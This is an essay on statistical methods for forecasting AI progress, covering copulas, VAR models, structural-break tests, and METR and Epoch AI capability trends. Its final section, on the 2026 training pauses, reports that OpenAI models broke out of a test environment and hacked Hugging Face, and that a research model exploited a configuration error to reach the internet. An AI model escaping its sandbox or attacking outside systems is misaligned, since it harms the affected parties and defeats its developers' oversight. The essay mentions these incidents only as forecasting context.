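The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which works with marginal distributions of any shape, however skewed. The forecaster draws two standard normal values with correlation ρ, converts each to its percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the marginal chosen for that quantity. For example, if the draws fall at the 84th and 70th percentiles, the simulation uses the 84th percentile of the forecaster's distribution for compute growth and the 70th percentile of the one for efficiency growth.

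Correlation alone doesn't determine the copula. The Clayton copula makes quantities fall together more reliably than they rise, which would suit a world where a funding collapse stops everything but a boom helps some inputs more than others. In this illustrative table, the Gaussian copula has ρ = 0.5, and the Clayton copula has the same Kendall rank correlation, which is based on how often two draws rank both quantities in the same order.

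| Copula | Both above their medians | Both in their top tenth | Both in their bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gaussian | 33% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Clayton | 33% | 1.8% | 5.3% |

The last two rows give similar results for ordinary outcomes but different results for extreme ones, where AI forecasters have almost no data. Someone planning for very fast progress should try several copulas and report the range of results.

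Copulas can also supply the dependence missing from forecasts that people have adjusted by hand. Eli Lifland, another developer of the AI Futures Model, moved his median arrival date from late 2030 to mid-2032 and raised the chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years from 43% to 60%. Changing the two distributions separately doesn't specify how they depend on each other. He could keep the dependence from the simulation by finding each run's percentile on both quantities, then replacing its values with those at the same percentiles of the adjusted distributions. That would also preserve the correlation that Kokotajlo doubts, so the method is appropriate only if the forecaster accepts that correlation.

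### Asking experts about dependence

Where neither data nor theory supplies a correlation, forecasters can ask experts. Few people have a feel for what a correlation of 0.4 means, so it helps to ask for a probability instead: "If compute growth turns out above your median, how likely is efficiency growth to be above yours?" For a Gaussian copula, an answer p converts to

ρ = sin(π × (p − 1/2)).

An answer of 60% gives 0.31, two-thirds gives 0.5, and 75% gives 0.71. Experts tend to round their answers, so the result is only a rough guide.

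To check the first answer, the forecaster asks a second question: what would the expert's median for efficiency growth be if compute growth came in at its 90th percentile? If ρ is 0.5, that median should move to about the 74th percentile of the original distribution. Asking the same question about the 10th percentile shows whether the expert expects stronger dependence when compute growth is low, which a Gaussian copula would not capture.

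The question also has to specify whether compute growth changes in the ordinary course of events or because a treaty forces it to, since an expert could reasonably give a high correlation in the first case and a low one in the second.

With three or more quantities, an expert's separate estimates of the pairwise correlations can contradict each other. If compute has a correlation of 0.8 with both efficiency and capability, the correlation between efficiency and capability must be at least 0.8² − (1 − 0.8²) = 0.28. If the expert answers zero, no joint distribution has all three correlations, and the forecaster should ask the expert which of them to change.

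Pooling experts' forecasts can remove the dependence between their answers. Suppose half of a panel expects fast growth in both compute and efficiency, and the other half expects slow growth in both. Pooling the answers to each question separately and then sampling each pool independently gives fast growth in both a quarter of the time, although half the panel expects it. Sampling an expert first and using all of that expert's answers together preserves the dependence. The Direct Approach model takes several inputs from an internal poll at Epoch AI but samples each one separately, so the simulation loses any tendency for the same people to be optimistic across all of them.

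### Using simulation models alongside a VAR

A VAR can only project patterns from the period it was fitted to, and the few years of AI data include no long compute slowdown and no fully automated research. Simulation models can represent both, which is a good reason to use them for forecasts beyond a year or two. Their weakness is that the dependence in their results usually comes from an equation nobody has tested. Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of what the model's assumptions imply, but no evidence that the equation is right.

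The number of models is also weak reassurance, because they share inputs. Tadepalli takes his software share from Whitfill and colleagues and his baseline substitutability from *GATE*. Both of his capability inputs and the AI Futures Model start from the same METR horizons. If those horizons are wrong, several forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

A VAR can still test a simulation model over the period both cover. The forecaster simulates the past few years many times, with realistic release dates and measurement errors, and fits the same small VAR to each artificial history and to the real one. If the real coefficients and correlations fall outside the range of nearly all the simulated ones, something in the equations is wrong. With about 15 quarters of data, this test will catch only large errors, and it can't test a mechanism that hasn't started to operate.

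The forecaster can also combine the two methods by using a simulation model to set the prior for the VAR. The prior could be centred on the long-run effect of compute on the horizon in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Because the evidence for that effect is thin, the prior should be wide enough for the data to shift the estimate.

When the data can't test the proposed mechanisms, the forecaster has to give each one a probability and report their results separately. Suppose there is an even chance that efficiency growth follows compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, and an even chance that it doesn't respond at all. With their value of 0.95 for λ/β, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by 50% in the first case and 26% in the second. A government that planned for the average, 38%, would be preparing for an outcome that neither assumption predicts.

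## Testing whether the dynamics have been stable

A VAR with constant coefficients assumes that, throughout the data, each series has a single long-run growth rate, the series respond to each other's past values in the same way, and the shocks keep the same sizes and correlations. A structural break is a lasting change in any of these. AI capability seems to have had one in 2024, in the middle of the usable data.

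Ignoring a break biases the growth rate and can also make the series look more persistent and more closely related than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute growth and capability growth both step up halfway through the sample by two standard deviations of their quarterly shocks, and that the shocks are independent. In units of the shock variance, each series then has a variance of 2 over the whole sample, 1 from the shocks and 1 from the step. The step also gives the two series a covariance of 1. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, and the correlation between neighbouring quarters of each series is also close to 0.5. A VAR fitted to these data would include this persistence and dependence as permanent features, although both come from a single event.

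### What break tests can detect in a short series

If the forecaster knows the date of a possible break, the standard tool is the Chow test. It fits the model separately to the data before and after that date and checks whether the two fits reduce the squared errors by more than chance would. For a growth rate alone, this amounts to comparing two averages:

t = (average growth after − average growth before) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

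where s is the standard deviation of the shocks and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of quarters before and after.

With five quarterly changes before the break and eight after it, a difference between the two periods has to be very large to be significant at the 5% level.

| What the VAR holds fixed | Smallest significant change (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Growth rate | 10 ECI points a year, if quarterly shocks have a standard deviation of 2 points |
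| Response to the series' own last value | About 1, for example from 0 to 1 |
| Size of the shocks | A tripling of their standard deviation |
| Correlation between two series' shocks | From 0 to 0.93 |

If ECI growth rose from 8 to 15 points a year, the test would detect the change less than 30% of the time. Changes in the responses and correlations, which a joint forecast depends on most, are practically undetectable. A result of "no significant break" is therefore weak evidence that the dynamics have been stable.

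Often the forecaster doesn't know the date of the change, so they run the test at every plausible date and keep the largest result. The largest of many results tends to be bigger by chance than a single result, so the threshold for t has to rise from about 2 to about 3. In the same example, this lowers the detection rate to about 15%. A forecaster who picks the date by looking at a chart has also searched over many dates, so the ordinary threshold is too low for them as well.

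The test result depends as much on where the sample starts as on the date of the break. Epoch AI's published scores for record-setting models give the quarterly gains in the ECI frontier. The average gain was 0.1 points a quarter between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and 4.0 from then until mid-2026. That gives t = 4.8, well above even the stricter threshold. But this sample starts just after GPT-4 came out, and for a year no model clearly beat it. Adding the previous quarter, which includes GPT-4's release, raises average growth before the break to 2.7 points a quarter and lowers t to 0.6, so the evidence for a break disappears. This calculation assumes that the frontier before GPT-4 stood at about 113, the score in the same table for a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

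Fits to levels usually look more decisive than comparisons of growth rates. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* finds that OpenAI's o3 lies above the long-run trend in time horizons with p = 0.006. But a random walk can stay above its old trend line for years without any change in its dynamics.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough published study, by Epoch AI in April 2026, compared how well eight curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, rather than running significance tests. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

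The slowest curve was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. A third was a line that could bend once, at a date estimated during fitting. The other five accelerated smoothly: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

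Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models and predicted the later ones. It then added one observation, refitted, predicted again, and continued to the end of the data. This method, called expanding-window validation, resembles real forecasting more closely than fitting the whole series does. Epoch AI measured the errors for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use the six-month errors as the main test.

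| Metric | End of first training period | Best-predicting curve |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Separate lines |
| METR time horizon | January 2024 | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | Single straight line |

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across the first three metrics combined. Reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions of the data: record-setters only, the main releases of three large developers, the best score on each day, and daily values interpolated between records.

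Several accelerating curves also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate. To test how robust the rankings were, it reran the comparison after dropping single observations, or a tenth of the days at a time, and kept any curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of the reruns. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at such restricted conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test was unlikely to detect a break. The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so it is unclear whether progress sped up on other kinds of work.

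The better result for separate lines also deserves less weight because the split, though it describes what happened well, was chosen with hindsight. The first training period for the ECI ends in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning model, so nobody could have drawn a second line then. The line with one automatic bend is a fairer guide to what a forecaster could have done at the time. The six-month windows also overlap, so one run of surprising models is counted many times. Finally, the comparison tests only whether growth rates changed, not whether the shocks or the links between series did, and a VAR needs those to be stable too.

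### When the capability series changed

Epoch AI's dates for the break differ by metric. In its newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that ECI growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The earlier ECI rate depends on estimates from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns are very uncertain. Its more recent estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

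The estimated doubling time for time horizons depends heavily on the period used to fit the trend. These are METR's estimates from January 2026, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released from | Old task suite | Revised suite | Growth a year, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
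| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 2019 row for the revised suite reuses their old scores. The windows are also nested, so the three rows are not independent estimates. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 drops the original GPT-4 and its November 2023 version, whose horizons on the revised suite were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. As in the ECI, the flat year after GPT-4 is therefore in the earlier window but not the later one.

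Revisions have also changed the estimated size of the acceleration. An early version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found growth from 2023 to 2025 to be within 11% of the rate since 2019. The current version reports that it was about 20% faster and gives a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. If the newest horizon falls by 20% and one from two years earlier is unchanged, a doubling time of 89 days becomes about 92, so the correction is much too small to remove the acceleration.

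Models released after METR published the original trend provide better evidence. That trend, a doubling every seven months, implies 2.4× growth in nine months. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports growth of about 6× over the nine months after publication, or a doubling every 106 days. METR also writes there that many people overstate the precision of the horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes a similar point about short windows, noting that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. Because models share much of this error, METR is more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

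The breaks in the ECI and the horizon are dated six months apart, in April and October 2024, but a single event could easily have produced both. Only three record-setting models on METR's suite came out between those dates: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The breaks differ more in size, since ECI growth nearly doubled and horizon growth rose by 40%, but one event can affect two measures unequally. A forecaster should treat them as one break, because both measures cover largely the same models.

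Some observers saw a second break in early 2026. Outside estimates put Anthropic's Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), but on Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. The published ECI records also give reason for caution, since they rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year, the same rate as before.

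### Training compute and what it predicts

Compute growth has also had a break. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Extending the earlier rate from 2020 to 2026 would project about 150 times as much compute as the later rate. Some of the slowdown may come from how the models were selected, since the two figures cover different sets of models and OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, an exceptionally large run for its time. A stability test on the data up to 2018 would not have predicted the slowdown, because such tests can only detect breaks that have already happened.

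Training compute shows no break in 2024 comparable to the one in capability. If anything, growth in hardware supply slowed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Capability growth sped up without faster growth in compute, its main physical input, so the relation between the two changed.

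Reasoning models explain a good part of this, because training compute excludes the extra compute they use on each answer. Alibaba released two versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same day in July 2025. In the ECI table, the reasoning version scores 144.8 and the ordinary one 139.0.

The Llama 3.1 family gives a rough estimate of how much training compute those 5.7 points correspond to. Its 8-billion-parameter model scores 115.4 and its 405-billion-parameter model scores 129.0. If training compute is proportional to model size, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 8 points, and 5.7 points correspond to a fivefold increase. The relationship varies with model size, so the estimate ranges from 3× to 18× depending on whether the smaller or larger half of the family is used. At either end of that range, a forecasting model fitted to data from before reasoning training would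 badly underpredict the capability of reasoning models from their pretraining compute.

The gap between training compute and total relevant compute is still widening. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Spending on compute, which includes training and use, is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. A VAR that includes only training compute will attribute the effects of these changes to algorithmic efficiency or to shocks.

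The current pace may also depend on a temporary source of growth, the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large enough share of compute spending that developers can no longer increase it faster than the rest. The ECI records to mid-2026 show no such slowdown yet.

### Curves that agree about the past

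A break is only one way to describe a series that sped up. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve for the growth of ability all fit METR's task results about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The saturating curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the others reach it at quite different dates.

Even if the doubling time is assumed to be constant, the forecast depends on the first year of data used to fit the trend. From Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes in February 2026, METR's three doubling times on the revised suite lead to a one-month horizon in February 2028, June 2027 or January 2027.

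Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data are also compatible with a plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had placed it far in the future. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

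That comparison is weaker than it looks because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in logarithms. Ge and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison unfair. Scoring in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the few latest models. A squared error of 27 means a typical miss of about 5 minutes, but matching the points that closely is not much of an achievement when the points themselves are so uncertain. METR's interval for GPT-5, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

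Later models provide a test of the S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On the old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 in August. The curve's height at its June inflection point must be roughly between these, so its ceiling is between about 190 and 280 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes, though its interval started at 110. With the revised suite's figures for o3 and GPT-5, the ceiling is between about 240 and 430 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 is far above it at 719.

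The headline figures are therefore inconsistent with this version of the plateau. METR's tentative corrections, described earlier, would bring Claude Opus 4.6's horizon back within the range of possible ceilings, but those corrections are very uncertain, and the ECI has also kept rising.

A second model in the paper is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier data can't distinguish the two. The ECI record rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 166 by September, roughly the usual pace, but three months of data are very little evidence against a gradual plateau.

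The theorem behind this second model covers a simple product of S-curves. The logarithm of an S-curve always bends downwards, so a product of them can only slow on a logarithmic scale, but the measured horizons sped up in 2024. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted avoids this problem by adding reasoning as a new factor partway through, which means it contains a break. They are still right that, if growth comes from a series of separate advances, its continuation depends on new ones arriving, which no test on past data can guarantee.

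### Whether acceleration depends on the scale

All these tests assume that equal steps on the capability scale mean equal amounts of progress. In August 2026, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objected that no existing scale has this property. If x is one measure of capability and y = f(x) is another that ranks models in the same order, then

y″ = f″(x) × (x′)² + f′(x) × x″,

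where primes on x and y denote rates of change over time. The first term depends on the choice of f, so a suitable f can turn steady progress into acceleration or remove an acceleration altogether. Horizons in hours have always accelerated, for example, even when their logarithms rose in a straight line.

The essay also explains how a measurement artefact could make progress on both the ECI and METR's suite appear to accelerate in 2024 without any change in the underlying rate. In the ECI, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, and many test the multi-step reasoning at which reasoning models excel. METR's suite combines single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds with longer tasks that start at about a minute, and the essay finds that progress speeds up roughly where models finish the first group and move on to the second. WeirdML, a single test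 with a shallower slope, shows no acceleration.

The scores of non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's table fit this explanation. The best of them rose by 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and then by 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If reasoning training had caused the whole break, these models should have continued at their old pace. A shift in the benchmarks would raise the scores of both kinds of model, but so would better training data or methods that developers applied to both, and the scores aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

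The seam in METR's suite is easier to check, because GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes was already beyond it. On the revised suite, horizons doubled every 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Both periods lie beyond the seam, so it can't explain the difference. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't either, since it would have made the first period look faster. However, the comparison depends on three noisy measurements. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106, and the two rates would be equal if its true horizon were 92 minutes.

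The objection hardly matters for some forecasts. Someone predicting the ECI that Epoch AI will publish next year has to account for the bend whether it came from the models or the benchmarks. The date on which a model first passes a given score is also the same on every scale that ranks models in the same order, although the extrapolation used to predict that date depends on the scale. The objection matters most when a forecaster takes faster growth in the index as evidence that AI research has sped up, or bases a claim about the economy on that growth.

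A forecaster can test whether newer benchmarks created the 2024 break in the ECI by refitting the index with only benchmarks older than the models they score. If the break disappears, it belongs in the measurement equation of the joint model and should not change the growth rate of true capability. If it remains, newer benchmarks did not create it, but the scale would still depend on the assumed logistic curve. Refitting with other S-shaped curves would show how much that assumption contributes to the break.

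## Forecasting when the dynamics may change

Changing dynamics can make a forecast wrong because some of the data may already be out of date, or because the future may differ from all of it. The simplest remedies need little data but address only the first problem. More flexible remedies need either a strong prior or far more data than the AI record contains.

### Shorter estimation windows

Dropping old data removes the bias from outdated observations but leaves fewer observations, which increases the variance. Suppose average quarterly growth changed by δ, with j quarters of data before the change and k after it, and the shocks have standard deviation σ. The average over the whole sample then estimates current growth with an expected squared error of

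δ² × (j/(j + k))² + σ²/(j + k).

Using only the quarters after the change gives σ²/k. The whole sample is better as long as

|δ| < σ × √(1/j + 1/k).

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which also appears in the Chow test. Dropping old data therefore improves the forecast once the true change exceeds one standard error, which is well below the size a test would reliably detect. A forecaster who waits for a significant result will often keep old data too long.

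The next table applies this to the previous section's example, with five quarters before the change, eight after it and quarterly shocks of 2 ECI points. The break-even change is 4.6 points a year.

| Data used (illustrative) | Typical error if growth rose by 3 points a year | Typical error if growth rose by 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 quarters | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 quarters since the change | 2.8 | 2.8 |
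| Latest 4 quarters | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The forecast interval should widen to reflect the shorter window. The random-walk formula gives a two-year forecast a standard deviation of 7.2 points with 13 quarters of data, 8.0 with eight and 9.8 with four.

Eight quarters are too few to estimate a VAR's lag coefficients. As a compromise, the forecaster can estimate growth rates from the recent quarters and the other parameters from the whole record. The forecaster should subtract each period's average growth before estimating those other parameters. Otherwise the change in average growth between periods will look like persistence and correlation.

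### Averaging over models

A forecaster who can't decide between windows or models can use several and give each a weight. In a simulation, the forecaster picks a model at random for each path, with probabilities equal to the weights. The variance of the combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, which measures how much the models disagree.

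Bayes' rule is one way to set the weights. The forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability density of the new data under that model, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose one model predicts that the ECI will gain 15 points a year and another predicts 8. Both have quarterly shocks of 2 points, and they start with equal weights. If the ECI gains 15 points in the next year, the faster model's weight rises to 82%.

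This rule assumes that one of the models is right. If all are wrong, the least wrong one can still end up with nearly 100% of the weight. Equal or slowly changing weights are safer with so little data. Similar models should also share a weight, because five versions of the same trend line would otherwise outweigh a single model with a different mechanism.

Averaging forecasts can't account for a change that none of the models includes. If all of them extrapolate recent growth at slightly different rates, the combined forecast still gives almost no probability to a sharp slowdown.

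### Regime mixtures

A regime mixture includes the slowdown explicitly. Suppose, for illustration, that average ECI growth over the next four years stays near 15 points a year with probability 0.7 or falls to 7 with probability 0.3. In each case the standard deviation is 2 points, which is what quarterly shocks of 2 points produce when averaged over four years. The mean is

0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 7 = 12.6,

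and the variance is

2² + 0.7 × 0.3 × (15 − 7)² = 4 + 13.4 = 17.4.

The standard deviation is therefore about 4.2 points, and 77% of the variance comes from not knowing the regime. Better estimates of growth within each regime would narrow the forecast only slightly.

The mean is also a poor summary, because growth near 12.6 points a year is unlikely in either regime. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives an 18% probability of growth between 10 and 12 points a year, compared with 6% in the mixture, and a 6% probability of growth above 19 points, compared with under 2% in the mixture.

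New data can change the regime probabilities quickly. If the ECI gained only 7 points in the first year, the probability of the slow regime would rise from 30% to 76%.

The starting probabilities are harder to justify. A regime-switching model estimates the chance of a change from how often changes have happened, but the usable AI record contains about one change. One change in 13 quarters gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 36% for the chance of a change in any quarter, which puts the chance of at least one change in the next two years between 2% and 97%. The forecaster has to use other evidence, such as investment plans, and should show how the result depends on the starting probabilities chosen. In this example, moving 10 percentage points of probability to the slow regime lowers expected growth by 0.8 points a year.

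### Joint extremes from a shared slowdown

A regime change that affects both compute and capability makes them dependent, and this dependence may be absent from the fitted data. Suppose compute grows by 0.70 OOM a year in the fast regime and 0.35 in the slow one, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each. Capability grows as in the last example and is independent of compute within each regime. Data from the fast regime alone would therefore show no correlation between the two.

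We next consider the chance that compute grows by less than 0.40 OOM a year and capability by less than 8 points. The last column uses a single joint normal distribution with the same means, variances and correlation as the mixture.

| Probability of the slow regime (illustrative) | Chance of both slow outcomes, mixture | Chance of both, single normal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 8% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.07% |

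The normal distribution is least accurate when the slowdown is unlikely. With a 5% chance of the slow regime, it understates the probability of the joint slowdown by a factor of more than 30, even though its correlation of 0.40 is correct. A forecaster who used only the fast regime's data would put that probability at about one in three million.

### Coefficients and shock sizes that drift

Regimes suit abrupt changes. For gradual ones, economists often use a VAR with time-varying parameters. Hardy and Korobilis (2025), in *Learning from crises*, give the standard equation for its coefficients as

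θ_t = θ_{t−1} + η_t,

where θ_t is the list of all the coefficients in quarter t and η_t is a random change with mean zero and covariance matrix Q. Each coefficient therefore follows a random walk. The sizes of the shocks can drift in the same way, with

log σ_t = log σ_{t−1} + ζ_t.

Here ζ_t is another random change. If its standard deviation is, for illustration, 0.2 a quarter, there is a 90% probability that the size of shocks in two years will be within a factor of 2.5 of today's. Letting shock sizes vary makes extreme outcomes more likely even if the central forecast stays the same.

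About 15 quarters of data are too few to estimate such a model without a strong prior. A VAR with two series and one lag has six coefficients that can change each quarter, so 13 usable quarters require estimating 78 coefficient values from 26 growth figures. The matrix Q adds as many as 21 more unknowns.

A dozen quarters of data are too few to estimate the drift in even a single growth rate. Suppose the ECI's growth rate drifts by 0.5 points a quarter and the shocks to quarterly growth have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of the change in growth from one quarter to the next is then 2 × 2² + 0.5² = 8.25, compared with 8 without drift. This 3% difference can't be detected with a dozen quarters, because the sampling error of the variance is about 50%. Comparing growth in the first half of the sample with growth in the second is more informative, but it gives only one observation.

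The prior on the speed of drift therefore strongly affects the width of the forecast. These standard deviations include uncertainty from future shocks and drift but not uncertainty about the current growth rate.

| Drift in the growth rate, points a quarter (illustrative) | Standard deviation of the two-year gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 |
| 1.0 | 15.4 |

Too strong a prior causes the opposite problem, preventing the model from adapting when the dynamics change. Hardy and Korobilis found that the standard model, with its many coefficients, often shrank the drift so much that the coefficients stayed nearly constant, even during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

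### An adaptive VAR on macroeconomic data

Hardy and Korobilis replace the random changes with observable series:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + γ × Z_{t−1}.

Here Z contains drivers such as measures of financial stress or consumer confidence, and γ is a table of their estimated effects (not the elasticity of earlier sections). A prior pulls most of these effects towards zero. The coefficients can move quickly when the drivers signal trouble and remain stable otherwise.

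The tests used data on output, inflation and a short-term interest rate, monthly for the US from 1985 to 2023 and quarterly for the euro area from 1975 to 2024. The benchmark was a VAR with constant coefficients, estimated by least squares. For US industrial production, the adaptive model reduced the squared error by 13% three months ahead but gave no improvement at one or two years. For US inflation, it reduced the error by 13% at three months and increased it by 4% at two years.

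The gains were larger for euro-area output. This table gives the squared errors relative to the benchmark, where 1 means no improvement.

| Model for euro-area GDP | One quarter ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant coefficients and shock sizes, with a prior | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Constant coefficients, varying shock sizes | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Randomly drifting coefficients and shock sizes | 0.44 | 0.67 |
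| Adaptive coefficients, varying shock sizes | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Most of the gain in two-year forecasts comes from adding a prior, and nearly all of the rest comes from letting shock sizes vary. Letting coefficients change helps mainly with forecasts one quarter ahead. For euro-area inflation, the error was 40% below the benchmark two years ahead but 68% above it one quarter ahead. The adaptive model was also weaker at predicting the lower tail of output growth, which is a drawback for anyone worried about a slowdown.

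These results may not carry over to AI. The first euro-area forecast already used about 100 quarters of data, and the first US forecast used more than 230 months. Hardy and Korobilis could also choose drivers that had signalled past crises. AI forecasters have no comparable set of drivers. Their sample also contains only one apparent break, so any series that moved in 2024 would seem to explain it.

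In one set of their simulations, with 50 observations and coefficients that switched between regimes, 40 drivers containing information about the timing of the changes reduced the errors in the coefficients by 26% to 63%, compared with random drift. Twenty drivers made of pure noise increased the errors by 32% to 48%. For the small AI VAR, two drivers would raise the number of coefficients from six to 18. It would be more realistic to choose one driver for theoretical reasons and give its effect a tight prior.

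### Forecasting capability for a given path of compute

A conditional forecast assumes a future path for one series and calculates the others. Let c be the assumed path of log compute and y the future values of capability, with unconditional forecasts μ_c and μ_y. If the forecast errors are jointly normal, the expected path of capability is

E(y | c) = μ_y + Σ_yc Σ_cc⁻¹ (c − μ_c),

and the remaining uncertainty is

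Cov(y | c) = Σ_yy − Σ_yc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cy.

Σ_cc and Σ_yy are the covariance matrices of the forecast errors for compute and capability. Σ_yc contains the covariances between the compute errors and the capability errors, and Σ_cy is its transpose. The formula multiplies each forecast error in compute by its usual association with capability.

Expected capability depends on the path compute takes as well as where it ends. In the invented VAR from earlier, suppose compute ends the second quarter 0.2 OOM below forecast. If the whole shortfall occurs in the first quarter, expected capability is 0.105 OOM lower by the end of the second. If it all occurs in the second quarter, expected capability is only 0.05 OOM lower, because part of compute's effect on capability is delayed.

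The formula can fail when the growth regime may change. Suppose compute grows by 0.40 OOM a year in the mixture with a 30% chance of slow growth. The normal formula predicts capability growth of 9.4 points. But compute growth that low raises the probability of the slow regime from 30% to 97%, so the correct forecast is 7.2 points. The forecaster should first update the regime probabilities and then apply the formula within each regime.

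This example also shows why a conditional forecast doesn't predict the effect of a policy. Low compute growth lowers the capability forecast only because it is evidence of the slow regime, perhaps one in which investors have lost interest. In this invented example, compute has no effect on capability within a regime. A government that forced compute growth down to 0.40 OOM would leave the regime probabilities unchanged, so expected capability growth would stay at 12.6 points.

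Restricting compute would almost certainly slow capability progress somewhat. Estimating how much requires causal evidence that the covariance matrix doesn't contain. Whitfill and colleagues base their slowdown projection on a causal equation, but that equation has little support.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately delayed training for safety reasons, and a model fitted to earlier data does not account for such delays. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some training stopped for two weeks and the largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused costly delays to frontier research.

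In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

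Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), though Anthropic may extend the delay if its security work isn't far enough along by January.

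If such delays only shift progress to a later date, they have little effect on the trend. With the ECI growing 14 points a year, an 11-day delay corresponds to 0.4 points and a six-week delay to 1.6 points, both less than a typical quarterly shock in the examples above. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can therefore change which company leads without much changing the frontier.

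If half of each compute shock usually carries over into the next quarter, a VAR fitted to growth rates would forecast a longer slowdown after a delayed run, even though growth should rebound when the run goes ahead. The forecaster should include the delay as a separate one-off term and reserve a slower regime for lasting changes.

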